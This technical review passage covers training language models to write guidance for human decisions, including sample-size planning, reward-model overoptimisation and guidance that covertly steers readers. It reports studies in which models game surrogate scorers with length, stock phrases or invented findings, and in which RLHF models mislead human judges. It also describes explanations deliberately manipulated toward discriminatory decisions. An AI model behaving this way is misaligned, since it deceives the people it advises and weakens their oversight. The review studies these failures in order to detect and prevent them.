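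Unequal numbers of decisions make matters worse. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version of the formula that allows for this:

$$\text{DE}=1+\rho\big[(cv^2+1)m-1\big]$$

Here $cv$ is the standard deviation of the number of decisions per person, divided by its mean. If $\rho$ is 0.1 and everyone makes 11 decisions, the design effect is 2.0. If the mean is still 11 but $cv$ is 1, the design effect is 3.1. The value of 0.18 from the HD-RL trial already includes some of this variation, since participants stopped when they liked. Limiting the number of decisions per person would make each decision more informative.

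The test also needs enough cases. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated studies in which people rate texts, and found that typical designs would usually miss a difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It varied the number of raters and texts, because a result from a few texts may not hold for others.

For a design with several arms and a change partway through, simulation is a more reliable way to choose the sample size than a formula. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used this method. The researchers fitted a mixed model to a pilot study of 57 people, replaced the estimated effects with the ones they wanted to be able to detect, and simulated data for 100 to 500 participants. They detected the effects in more than 80% of the simulations with 300 participants, so they recruited 304.

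Five arms of 370 people each would require 1,850 people and about 20,500 decisions, nearly as many as Shu and colleagues collected to train the simulator. Measuring a loss of skill takes even more people. If half of a 370-person arm loses its guidance for the last ten decisions, comparing that half with an equally large group that never had guidance can detect a difference of about 7 points. Detecting a 3-point loss would require more than 1,000 people in each group.

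A developer who can't recruit that many people should keep three arms: no help, trained guidance, and a plain verdict. The comparison between DPO and reinforcement learning can wait, because it matters only if guidance is worth showing.

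## When the model learns to please the scorer

Fine-tuning raises the scores that a surrogate scorer gives to the model's guidance. At first, people's decisions usually improve as well. Past some point, the scores keep rising while decisions stop improving or get worse. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it is a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

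### How the score and the decisions come apart

Developers fit the scorer to existing guidance and check it on more of the same kind. Shu and colleagues, for example, tested their decision simulator on texts by three models they did not train. During fine-tuning, however, it scored texts by Qwen, a model that changed with every update. A scorer has learned from few texts like these, so its errors on them are likely to be larger.

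Training also favours the texts with the highest scores. A text can score highly because it helps people or because the scorer overrates it, and training makes both kinds more common. So the scorer's errors don't average out the way they would if developers only used it to estimate the average quality of a batch of texts.

A scorer can also fit its own training data too closely. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that a reward model's loss on new comparisons can rise after a single pass through the training data.

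### Choosing the best of many texts

Suppose a model writes many texts about an X-ray. On average, 60% of doctors decide correctly after reading a text, and this share varies between texts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The scorer predicts the share for each text with a random error that also has a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer picks the text with the highest prediction.

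The last two columns of the table add an error by the scorer. One text in 100 reports an invented finding. The scorer predicts that 90% of doctors who read that text will decide correctly, but only 40% do.

| Texts to choose from | Predicted, random errors only | Actual, random errors only | Predicted, with the flaw | Actual, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 64% | 68% | 63% |
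| 10 | 71% | 65% | 73% | 63% |
| 100 | 78% | 69% | 86% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 71% | 90% | 40% |

With random errors only, the prediction rises twice as fast as the share of correct decisions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. If $v$ is a text's true value, $s$ its score, $\mu$ the average of both, and the value and the error are independent and normally distributed, then

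$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2+\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

Here the two variances are equal, so the fraction is one half. The developer should expect a text to be worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still indicates a better text.

With the flaw, the share of correct decisions peaks at about eight candidates and eventually falls far below the 60% that a text chosen at random would give. The chance that at least one text contains an invented finding is 10% among ten texts and 63% among 100, and such a text nearly always gets the highest score. Gao and colleagues argue that errors of this second kind, where the scorer fails on texts unlike its training data, cause most of the decline in their experiments.

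### The curves for reward models

Measuring the decline with human judgements would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced people with a large "gold" reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and smaller reward models learned from up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses, and checked the results with the gold model.

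They measured how far the model had moved by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score's gain followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the scorer and its data. The best-of-n gain peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

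Larger scorers and more data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training on the same data four times didn't. A scorer for guidance would probably need more than 2,000 comparisons, because human decisions are very noisy and the gold model's labels had no noise.

A larger language model did not overoptimise more. It started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at about the same distance. The experiments used models much weaker than today's, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a scorer. They also note that the curves don't capture differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. In guidance, those differences include the gap between texts people prefer and texts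 that help them decide.

### Why DPO is not exempt

DPO has no separate reward model, but it produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They trained with DPO and two related methods, using seven settings for how far the model could move from the reference model. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

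The win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point. With loose limits on this movement, the models often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO. IPO trains toward a fixed margin between the preferred and rejected texts, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

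This happens because DPO learns a scorer inside the language model. The score it implies for a text is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the loss does not directly limit this score for texts outside the preference pairs.

Rafailov and colleagues show this with three responses. Suppose a model can write texts A, B and C about a scan, and the reference model is equally likely to write A and B. One label ranks A above B, another ranks B above A, and none covers C. The loss is lowest whenever the model gives A and B equal probabilities, even if both are small. A model that writes A and B 49% of the time each therefore has the same loss as one that writes them 1% of the time each and C 98% of the time, even though C could be excellent or dangerous.

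In a small simulation with a single preference between two sequences, DPO and both related methods shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

When a surrogate scorer ranks the pairs, its mistakes also enter the labels. Sampling new pairs from the latest model gives the scorer more chances to misjudge unfamiliar texts.

The usual training statistics are little help in detecting this problem. For models of a given size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between quality and either the training loss or how accurately the implied scores ranked the pairs. As the probability of the preferred texts fell, quality first rose and then declined, so a fall in that probability is ambiguous too.

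### How far a given amount of data can take the model

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the permitted KL divergence, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the true reward between responses, and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given request. If rewards are normally distributed, they prove that the average gain is at most

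$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Letting the model move further raises the limit until the divergence $K$ reaches roughly $\log(pM)$, after which only more data can raise it. If $p$ is 1%, the limit on the gain with 10,000 comparisons is $3.3\sigma$, reached at a divergence of 5.3. With 100,000 comparisons, the limit is only about 20% higher, at $3.9\sigma$, and is reached at a divergence of 7.6.

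The researchers tested the predicted growth using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of $\log M$, although $\log M$ itself fitted about as well for the smallest scorer. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Preference labels based on four decisions per text are about as unreliable, though the random noise mostly reversed labels for pairs of similar quality.

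Developers cannot calculate a safe distance for guidance directly from the formula, because nobody knows $p$ for guidance. Also, Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted responses from the starting model, without training a model or collecting human preferences.

### When a better score means better decisions

In *When Do Surrogate Updates Improve Decisions?*, Shen (2026) studies this question for a single training step. Shen compares $g_L$, the gradient of the surrogate loss, with $g_D$, the gradient of the decision risk, which is the negative of the expected reward. Both gradients are taken with respect to the trainable weights only. Shen assumes that neither gradient changes abruptly and that $g_L$ is not zero.

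The main result is strict. Every small step that improves the surrogate also improves decisions if and only if the two gradients point in the same direction:

$$g_D=c\,g_L\quad\text{for some }c>0$$

Suppose one small change to the model's weights makes its guidance more specific, which raises both the score and the share of correct decisions by 3 points. Another change makes the guidance more confident, which raises the score by 2 points but lowers the share of correct decisions by 2 points.

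| Change | Score | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | +3 | +3 |
| More confident | +2 | −2 |
| Both | +5 | +1 |
| More specific, and twice the increase in confidence | +7 | −1 |

The last change has the highest score but makes decisions worse. Early in training, the benefit of more specific text can hide the harm from more confident text. Once the guidance is as specific as it can usefully be, making it more confident is the only way left to raise the score, and decisions get worse. This would produce the rise and fall seen in the measured curves.

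For a real step, Shen bounds how far the two improvements can differ. Let $\Lambda$ be the improvement in the surrogate, $U$ the improvement in decisions, $g$ the gradient from one training example, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For any $c\ge 0$,

$$|U-c\Lambda|\le\eta\,\lVert g_D-c\,g_L\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(\beta_D+c\,\beta_L)\lVert g\rVert^2$$

The first term measures the mismatch in direction. The second covers the error from taking finite steps, where $\beta_D$ and $\beta_L$ limit how fast the gradients can change. Adding these terms over a training run shows that decisions improve over the whole run if $c$ times the total surrogate improvement exceeds the accumulated bound. Training fewer weights can reduce the mismatch but can also rule out the best solutions.

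Shen tested the theory on a small language model answering multiple-choice maths questions. The surrogate was the loss on written solutions, and the decision was the model's choice of answer. Even with correct solutions, the cosine between the two gradients was 0.074, so they were almost perpendicular. With deliberately corrupted labels it fell to −0.605, and in all five runs Shen found a step that improved the surrogate but made the answers worse.

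For guidance, developers would have to estimate $g_D$ from how people respond to small changes in the text. The guarantees also don't cover training on the model's own outputs, which change as it learns, as in reinforcement learning with HD-RL. The theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a good scorer can stop working than for certifying a training run.

### What overoptimised guidance looks like

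Writing longer answers is the best-documented way models learn to please the scorer. Gao and colleagues saw optimised models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explained more of DPO's implied scores in weaker models and in models that had to stay close to the reference model. Correcting for length changed the curves but didn't remove overoptimisation.

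A model can also please the scorer with stock phrases. *ECHO* (2026) links preference optimisation to "vocabulary collapse". A model that writes guidance might learn that "compare both lung bases" scores well and write it about every scan. There is less direct evidence that models adopt a confident tone or invent findings to score well, but both are likely wherever the scorer can't check a statement against the case.

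| Form | Why a scorer might overrate it | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Longer texts helped more often in the rated data | Texts grow and people take longer, but decide no better |
| Stock phrases | A phrase that helped on some cases gets credit on all | Guidance for different cases shares sentences, and swapping it between cases barely changes the score |
| Confident tone | Firm wording went with correct findings in the rated data | Removing words such as "clearly" lowers the score, and firm statements are wrong more often than before |
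| Invented findings | The scorer responds to a plausible finding without verifying it | Experts find more false statements as the score rises |

Some checks don't require an expert. In HD-RL, a point of guidance can quote a short example from the post, so a program could count the quotations that don't appear in it. For X-rays, though, developers would have to pay radiologists to check a random sample of statements.

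The most general sign that the model has learned to please the scorer is a widening gap between predicted and actual decisions. If the simulator predicts that people will decide correctly 80% of the time with the trained model's guidance, but they do so only 65% of the time, training has probably exploited the simulator's errors, even if the guidance looks fine.

### Penalties and multiple scorers

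A penalty for moving away from the reference model slows helpful and harmful changes alike. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty gave a higher surrogate score at a given distance from the reference model but no better gold score. Its effect was like stopping training earlier, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. Developers still need other evidence to decide how large the penalty should be.

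*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) proposes a version of DPO with a mathematical guarantee. Such a guarantee can only concern the preferences behind the labels, so it doesn't protect people's decisions if a scorer consistently labels the less helpful text as better.

Using several scorers helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose five scorers predict 90%, 90%, 90%, 50% and 40% for one text, and all predict 70% for another. Averaging favours the first text, 72% to 70%, but taking the lowest prediction favours the second, on which the scorers agree.

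Shu and colleagues average five networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. Averaging them can smooth out chance differences, but an error from the shared data or language model will probably appear in all five.

### Refitting on new guidance

Refitting deals with the cause more directly, because the scorer learns from the latest model's texts. SLOG's first design refitted its scorer in every round. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this approach over four rounds on small language models, with a larger reward model in place of people.

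After one round, heavy optimisation pushed the gold score below its starting level. After four rounds it stayed above that level even when the model had moved a long way. Three choices mattered:

- Training each new scorer on the pooled data from all rounds worked best.
- Combining the scorers from different rounds worked no better than using the latest one when the scorers were small. With larger scorers, averaging them or taking the lowest score came close to pooling the data.
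- Restarting the language model from its original version in each round was the most reliable. A model that had already overoptimised was hard to repair by further training.

Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. This fits what Gao and colleagues had predicted earlier, that dividing the same total distance into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the true score. Under that formula, each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount.

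Refitting a scorer for guidance need not require more human decisions in total. Shu and colleagues could have divided their 21,263 decisions into four batches of about 5,300 and collected each later batch on guidance from the latest model. The first scorer would be less accurate, but the later ones would learn from the kind of text they score. Evidence from simulated labels makes this the most promising way to use a limited number of human decisions, although nobody has yet tested it on human decisions about guidance.

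### Stopping and testing with people

Early stopping on fresh human decisions means saving several versions of the model during training, testing them on people and keeping the best. The DPO curves suggest that the first versions should be saved well before the end of the first pass. Shu and colleagues trained for three passes through about 1,130 posts and tested a single version from each method, so their trial can't show whether an earlier version would have been better.

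Detecting even a 10-point difference takes about 1,040 decisions per version, so developers can compare only a few widely spaced versions and will miss a small decline.

Choosing the best version also repeats the problem from the worked example, with human decisions as the noisy score. If five equally good versions each get 1,040 decisions, the winner will look about 3 points better than it really is. The reported result should therefore come from a final test with people and cases that developers have not used to choose a version.

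The final human test can reveal errors that the scorers share, but it can't prevent overoptimisation. A second scorer, trained on separate decisions and left out of fine-tuning, is a cheaper check between human tests. If its score falls while the training scorer's score rises, developers should pause fine-tuning and collect new decisions. If both scores rise, the scorers may still share an error, especially if they use the same language model to process the guidance.

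## Guidance that steers people instead of informing them

Overoptimisation happens because the scorer mispredicts how people will decide, but another problem remains even if its predictions are perfect. A language model can work out the answer itself and choose words that steer people towards it. People's accuracy then rises as long as the model is usually right, although the people themselves are no better at judging the case.

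Suppose a scan shows a hazy patch that could be pneumonia or a scar from an old infection. "Compare the patch with the earlier scan" helps a doctor tell the two apart. "Note the worrying haze, typical of active infection" pushes the doctor towards diagnosing pneumonia. This second text contains an implied verdict, a conclusion that the wording conveys without stating. If the patient does have pneumonia, both texts can lead to the right diagnosis, so a scorer trained on decisions could rate them equally.

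### Implied verdicts in HD-RL's data

Shu and colleagues searched the guidance that people read during data collection for implied verdicts. They made one list of words that suggest a human author, such as "awkward" and "typo", and another of words that suggest a machine, such as "balanced" and "polished". People judged AI-written posts correctly 65.3% of the time when the guidance named AI-like features and 37.3% of the time when it named human-like features.

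The AI judge's bias towards human-like features was almost as strong for AI-written posts (83.6% of its choices) as for human-written ones (91.1%).

These figures are observational, because nobody assigned the features at random. An obviously formulaic post may lead a model to mention its balance and also be easy for people to recognise without help. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guidance. The guidance's wording probably matters, since their decision simulator could barely predict people's answers from the posts alone. Researchers could use the released data for a better check by comparing people who read the same post with guidance that named different kinds of features.

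The categories also need a clearer definition. Shu and colleagues report that 52.8% of the guidance for AI-written posts used AI-like words. If people had been right 65.3% of the time with that guidance and 37.3% with the rest, their overall accuracy would have been about 52%. It was 41.2%, which implies that only about 14% of the decisions belonged to the AI-like group. Perhaps many guidance texts used both kinds of words and the researchers counted most of those as human-like.

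Examples of the trained model's guidance suggest that it learned to use these words. For an AI-written post about a university project, HD-RL's guidance pointed to "carefully balanced disclaimers" and "emotionally calibrated appeals", while guidance from the model trained on the AI judge's preferences pointed to "emotional authenticity". HD-RL's guidance also described personal details as "highly specific autobiographical details" in a human-written post and as "structured self-disclosure" in an AI-written one. The feature is much the same in both posts, but the adjectives hint at whether a human or an AI wrote them.

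In the trial, people with HD-RL's guidance correctly identified 63.0% of AI-written posts, before statistical adjustment. That is close to the 65.3% that people had identified earlier with untrained guidance when it named AI-like features. Training may therefore have taught the model mainly to choose adjectives that fit its own guess. This comparison is only suggestive because the posts and people differed between the two results.

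### A useful cue or a disguised recommendation

The guidance "Look for neatly balanced contrasts" could influence a reader in two ways. The reader might search the post, find such contrasts and conclude that a machine wrote it. Or the reader might take the word "neatly" as a hint and answer "AI" without checking.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by using the pairs of posts, since each AI-written post is a rewrite of a human-written one. They could show people one post with the guidance written for the other, leaving out quoted examples that would reveal the swap. Readers who check the guidance against the text should notice that the human-written post lacks the balanced contrasts, while those who take the guidance as a verdict will answer "AI" to both posts. The percentages below are invented to show the difference.

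| Features named | Post shown | "AI" answers if people check | "AI" answers if people take the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-like | AI-written | 65% | 65% |
| AI-like | Human-written (swapped) | 35% | 65% |
| Human-like | Human-written | 35% | 35% |
| Human-like | AI-written (swapped) | 65% | 35% |

An ordinary trial has no swapped posts, so people would be right 65% of the time under either explanation.

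The test only works with features that are much rarer in the other kind of post. Informal words, for example, occur in both kinds, so a careful reader who looks for them in an AI-written post will find them and may answer "human". Some of the wrong answers behind the 37.3% may therefore come from people who correctly spotted a feature that doesn't distinguish the two kinds.

A simpler test is to show people or a model the guidance without the case and ask for the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, a 2020 paper on explanations of model outputs, uses a test of this kind. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) counts an explanation as leaking if a second model can predict the output from the explanation alone. It then measures how much explanations improve the second model's predictions, separately for those that leak and those that don't, and averages the two:

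$$\text{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{not leaking}}\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the rise in the share of correct predictions when the second model sees the explanation as well as the input. Suppose 80 of 100 pieces of guidance leak the answer and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other 20 raise it by 2 points. The plain average is 16.4 points and the adjusted average is 11. The 2-point rise is the most informative figure because it measures how little the guidance helps when it doesn't leak the answer.

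Leakage isn't always a fault. By the same test, explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time in one collection and 97% in another. Text that points to the edge of a collapsed lung will always suggest that diagnosis, however neutral its wording.

But a scorer can reward text that contains only leakage. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tested explanations on language models in place of readers, with the class names hidden. An "explanation" that only named the predicted class beat every real method. A decision simulator would probably also give high scores to text that names the answer. HD-RL's prompt forbids a final verdict but not suggestive adjectives.

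### Explanations optimised for a chosen decision

In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) deliberately steered people. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a text was biased or toxic. They saw an AI's recommendation and an explanation that scored how much each feature or word contributed to it.

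1. The researchers collected 15 decisions from each of 272 people, using standard explanations and randomly altered ones.
2. They trained a small neural network to predict a person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. It was right between 65% and 79% of the time, depending on the task.
3. They chose a target decision for each new case and adjusted an explanation until the network predicted that people would make it.
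4. They showed the altered explanations to new participants.

If $\hat a$ is the target decision, $m$ the AI's recommendation (+1 or −1) and $e_j$ the score of feature $j$, the third step solves

$$\min_{e}\;-\log P_H(\hat a\mid x,m,e)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j e_j\Big)=m$$

The constraint makes the scores support the recommendation overall. But the optimisation began with random scores and never used the AI model, so the altered explanations had no connection to how the AI reached its recommendation.

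In the first test, the targets were discriminatory, such as "high income" for every man and "low income" for every woman. Compared with standard explanations, the steered explanations significantly widened the gap in participants' false positive rates between men and women in the income task, and between black and white defendants in the reoffending task. In the biased-text task, the significant effect was on false negatives. In the toxicity task, the effect on false positives was only marginally significant.

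The second test used helpful targets produced by a method that combines a person's independent judgment with the AI's recommendation. Participants became significantly more accurate in every task except toxicity, where people with standard explanations were already right more than 80% of the time. Li and Yin recruited this group separately, so differences between participants may explain part of the gain.

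The same procedure made decisions more accurate or more discriminatory, depending on the target. In both tests, participants rated the altered explanations about as transparent and useful as the standard ones. Higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that people understand the cases better.

In *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*, Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) steered people by choosing which explanations to show them. Participants traded one company's shares for 60 simulated days, while an AI predicted whether the price would rise, fall or stay about level. Three heat maps and six sentences explained the possible outcomes. Each of the nine could be shown or hidden, giving $2^9=512$ combinations.

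The researchers' method, X-Selector, predicts what order a person would place after seeing each combination. A separate trading algorithm decides what order the person should place. X-Selector then shows the combination with the smallest expected difference between the two:

$$\hat e=\arg\min_{e}\big|\,\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{user}}\mid e]-\mathbb{E}[d_{\text{AI}}]\,\big|$$

Participants never saw the algorithm's order, so the selection of explanations worked as a hidden recommendation.

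| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 33% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People who finished with X-Selector | 39 | 35 |
| Did it bring orders closer to the algorithm's? | Yes | No |
| Profit compared with explaining only the AI's prediction | Higher | Similar |
| Profit compared with showing all nine items | Higher | Lower |

Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people noticed when the AI was poor and stopped following it. This is less reassuring for medicine, because traders see the next day's price while doctors may wait weeks for a diagnosis. Resisting the poor AI's guidance also did not make people richer. The correlation between following the algorithm and final wealth was only 0.048.

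The evidence is also limited. The comparison groups came from an earlier experiment, and everyone in a scenario traded over the same 60 days, so the ranking could change with a different price history. *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024) tested a related design and concluded that it benefited users who followed the nudges. The effect on people who follow a nudge in the wrong direction is more important.

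Shu and colleagues criticise both methods for steering people towards a target without clarifying the truth. A similar objection applies to HD-RL, which rewards correct decisions regardless of how the text produces them. HD-RL uses the truth as its target during training, but afterwards any steering is towards the model's own guess.

### Convincing without being correct

Training on human approval has a weaker link to the truth. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. The story experiment used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences between chatbots.

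| | Story questions, specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong judgments, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more correct. People put at least as much effort into judging the trained models, so carelessness doesn't explain the results. In the story task, the trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics or carefully selected quotations. In the programming task, their wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

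The programming reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. It correlated with people's judgments at 0.59, almost as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63), but it also missed the kinds of errors that people missed. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the trained models misled people much less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found serious flaws in these experiments. The code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward models were not given the stories. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

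Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with full stories, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they went back to the shortened stories, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The newer model or the written reasoning must therefore explain part of the difference. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain a model on the programming task, where the code had cut short about a third of the prompts.

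They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the original experiments show how strong the effect is in normal training. Their criticism is convincing for the story questions. The programming result is now less certain, but nobody has overturned it.

These studies suggest that guidance is most likely to steer people when the model can't determine the right answer or the scorer can't check it. A reward based on correct decisions prevents the worst cases, because text that persuades people of a wrong answer scores badly. But the model can still learn to write persuasively, which becomes harmful when it is wrong about a new case.

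### Persuasion and oversight

Current models are very persuasive in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated how much they agreed with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages with an AI or a person who argued for the policy. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, although the debaters had been paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win cash prizes. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations.

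The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. The debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points after practising against it. But when Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and about 51 words a message, it did no better than those debaters.

Guidance is more like the limited AI, since it is a few lines long and doesn't reply to objections. A length limit should therefore make guidance less persuasive but not harmless, because the limited AI matched the practised debaters, who moved opinions by 9.7 points compared with a chat about something else.

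These policy questions had no agreed right answer, so the study can't show whether people ended up better informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) describes a more suitable design, in which people take a quiz for money while a person or a language model argues for correct or incorrect answers. A test of guidance could use the same design. If guidance raises accuracy when it supports the right answer and lowers it just as much when it supports the wrong one, it probably works by persuasion. If it raises accuracy when right but does little harm when wrong, people are probably checking it.

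Persuasive text also weakens human oversight of AI. Shu and colleagues cite *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, for the argument that training on users' preferences can degrade oversight because people favour fluent and agreeable text. Training on decisions instead removes the direct reward for being agreeable, but it doesn't make a doctor who unknowingly adopts the model's conclusion any more likely to catch its mistakes.

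### Is steering towards the truth a kind of help?

One reply is that people want the right answer, so guidance that leads them to it helps them. Patients, for example, accept a specialist's advice without being able to check it. In HD-RL's task, models recognised AI-written posts far better than people did, so insisting that people judge independently would leave many of them with wrong answers.

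This is a good argument for relying on an accurate model, but it supports stating the model's verdict more than implying it. Developers can publish how often stated verdicts are right and attach a confidence level to each one, so readers can decide how much weight to give it. When a verdict is only implied, readers may not realise that they are following the model.

Steering also makes people err on the same cases. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time with either of two kinds of guidance. With informative guidance, their errors are independent. Steering guidance points to the right answer 80% of the time, and doctors are right 95% of the time when it is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. If a hospital follows the majority of its doctors, the results are as follows.

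| Doctors reading the scan | Informative guidance | Steering guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 82% |
| 5 | 94% | 81% |

Second opinions help much less when the same text has steered everyone. A test that scores each decision separately would miss this cost.

The reward also affects how strongly the model steers. Let $p$ be the probability that a post is AI-written, given everything the model can tell from it, and let $q$ be the share of readers who answer "AI". If the reward is the share of correct decisions, its expected value is

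$$pq+(1-p)(1-q)$$

Whenever $p$ is above one half, this keeps rising with $q$, so the best text convinces everyone. With a logarithmic reward like HD-RL's, the expected value is, apart from a constant,

$$p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is highest at $q=p$. If the model is 70% sure that a machine wrote the post, the best text leaves 30% of readers answering "human". Their expected accuracy is then 58%, compared with 70% if everyone followed the model. The logarithm therefore limits steering when the model is unsure, but lowers accuracy. In HD-RL this holds only roughly, because training also rescales the rewards for each post. The logarithm also doesn't help readers who disagree with the model judge the post better.

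Steering is reasonable for low-stakes decisions where the model is far more accurate than people and nobody expects them to catch its errors. It is a poor choice when the doctor is there as a safeguard, because it leads the doctor to repeat the model's mistakes.

### Arguments on both sides

ConfGuide's format, which gives arguments for and against each possible diagnosis, makes it harder for guidance to favour one answer. Fukuchi and Yamada's first experiment offers some evidence for this. When the AI was right 75% of the time, people earned more if they saw only the explanations for its prediction, but when it was right 33% of the time, they earned more if they saw the explanations for every outcome. Showing several sides seems to weaken steering, including when the AI is right and following it would help.

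A balanced format can still imply a verdict if one side gets vivid details and the other gets vague possibilities. Developers can test for this by asking readers which answer they think the writer favours. Forced balance also misleads when the evidence is one-sided. A doctor looking at an obviously collapsed lung doesn't need two sentences arguing against that diagnosis. The format is most useful when the model is uncertain.

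### Pointers that readers can check

A pointer such as "Look for a blurred diaphragm outline" directs the reader to check the case itself. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely let people and an AI together do better than either alone, and its title suggests that explanations need to help people verify the AI's answer. But checking that a feature is present isn't enough. The models that Wen and colleagues trained sometimes quoted real passages from the story in support of wrong answers, which made those answers hard to reject even for people who checked the story.

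A useful pointer also has to distinguish between the possible answers. If a share $\pi$ of patients have pneumonia, and a feature appears in a share $f_1$ of those patients and $f_0$ of the others, the probability of pneumonia in a patient with the feature is

$$\frac{\pi f_1}{\pi f_1+(1-\pi)f_0}$$

Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia. A feature found in 60% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without it raises the probability of pneumonia to 43%. A feature found in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 85% of those without it raises the probability only to 21%, although doctors who look for it will usually find it. Developers could estimate these frequencies from scans with known diagnoses, include them in the guidance, and remove pointers that are true but don't help distinguish the two groups. This would take a lot of labelled data, and rare combinations of features would remain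 hard to assess.

### Tests for faithfulness and leakage

A faithfulness test checks whether the reasons in a text are the ones the model relied on. Li and Yin's altered explanations would fail any good faithfulness test, because the researchers made them without using the AI model. Participants couldn't tell that the explanations had been altered, so developers have to run these tests themselves. The tests are imperfect, since attribution methods can disagree.

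Faithful guidance accurately describes what the model relied on, but it can still steer people. For example, a model may have relied on balanced contrasts to judge who wrote a post, and its judgment may be wrong. Developers therefore also need to check whether the guidance reveals the model's answer. They can get that answer from the model separately, then show people the guidance without the case and ask them to guess it. If people usually guess correctly, developers can reword the guidance or state the answer openly.

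They could also penalise leakage during training. Let $q(y\mid x,e)$ be the predicted share of people who decide correctly with the case and the guidance, and $q(y\mid e)$ the share who would guess correctly from the guidance alone. One possible reward is

$$r=\log q(y\mid x,e)-\mu\log\max\{q(y\mid e),\,0.5\}$$

where $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. The lower limit of 0.5 stops the model from earning extra reward for text that is misleading on its own.

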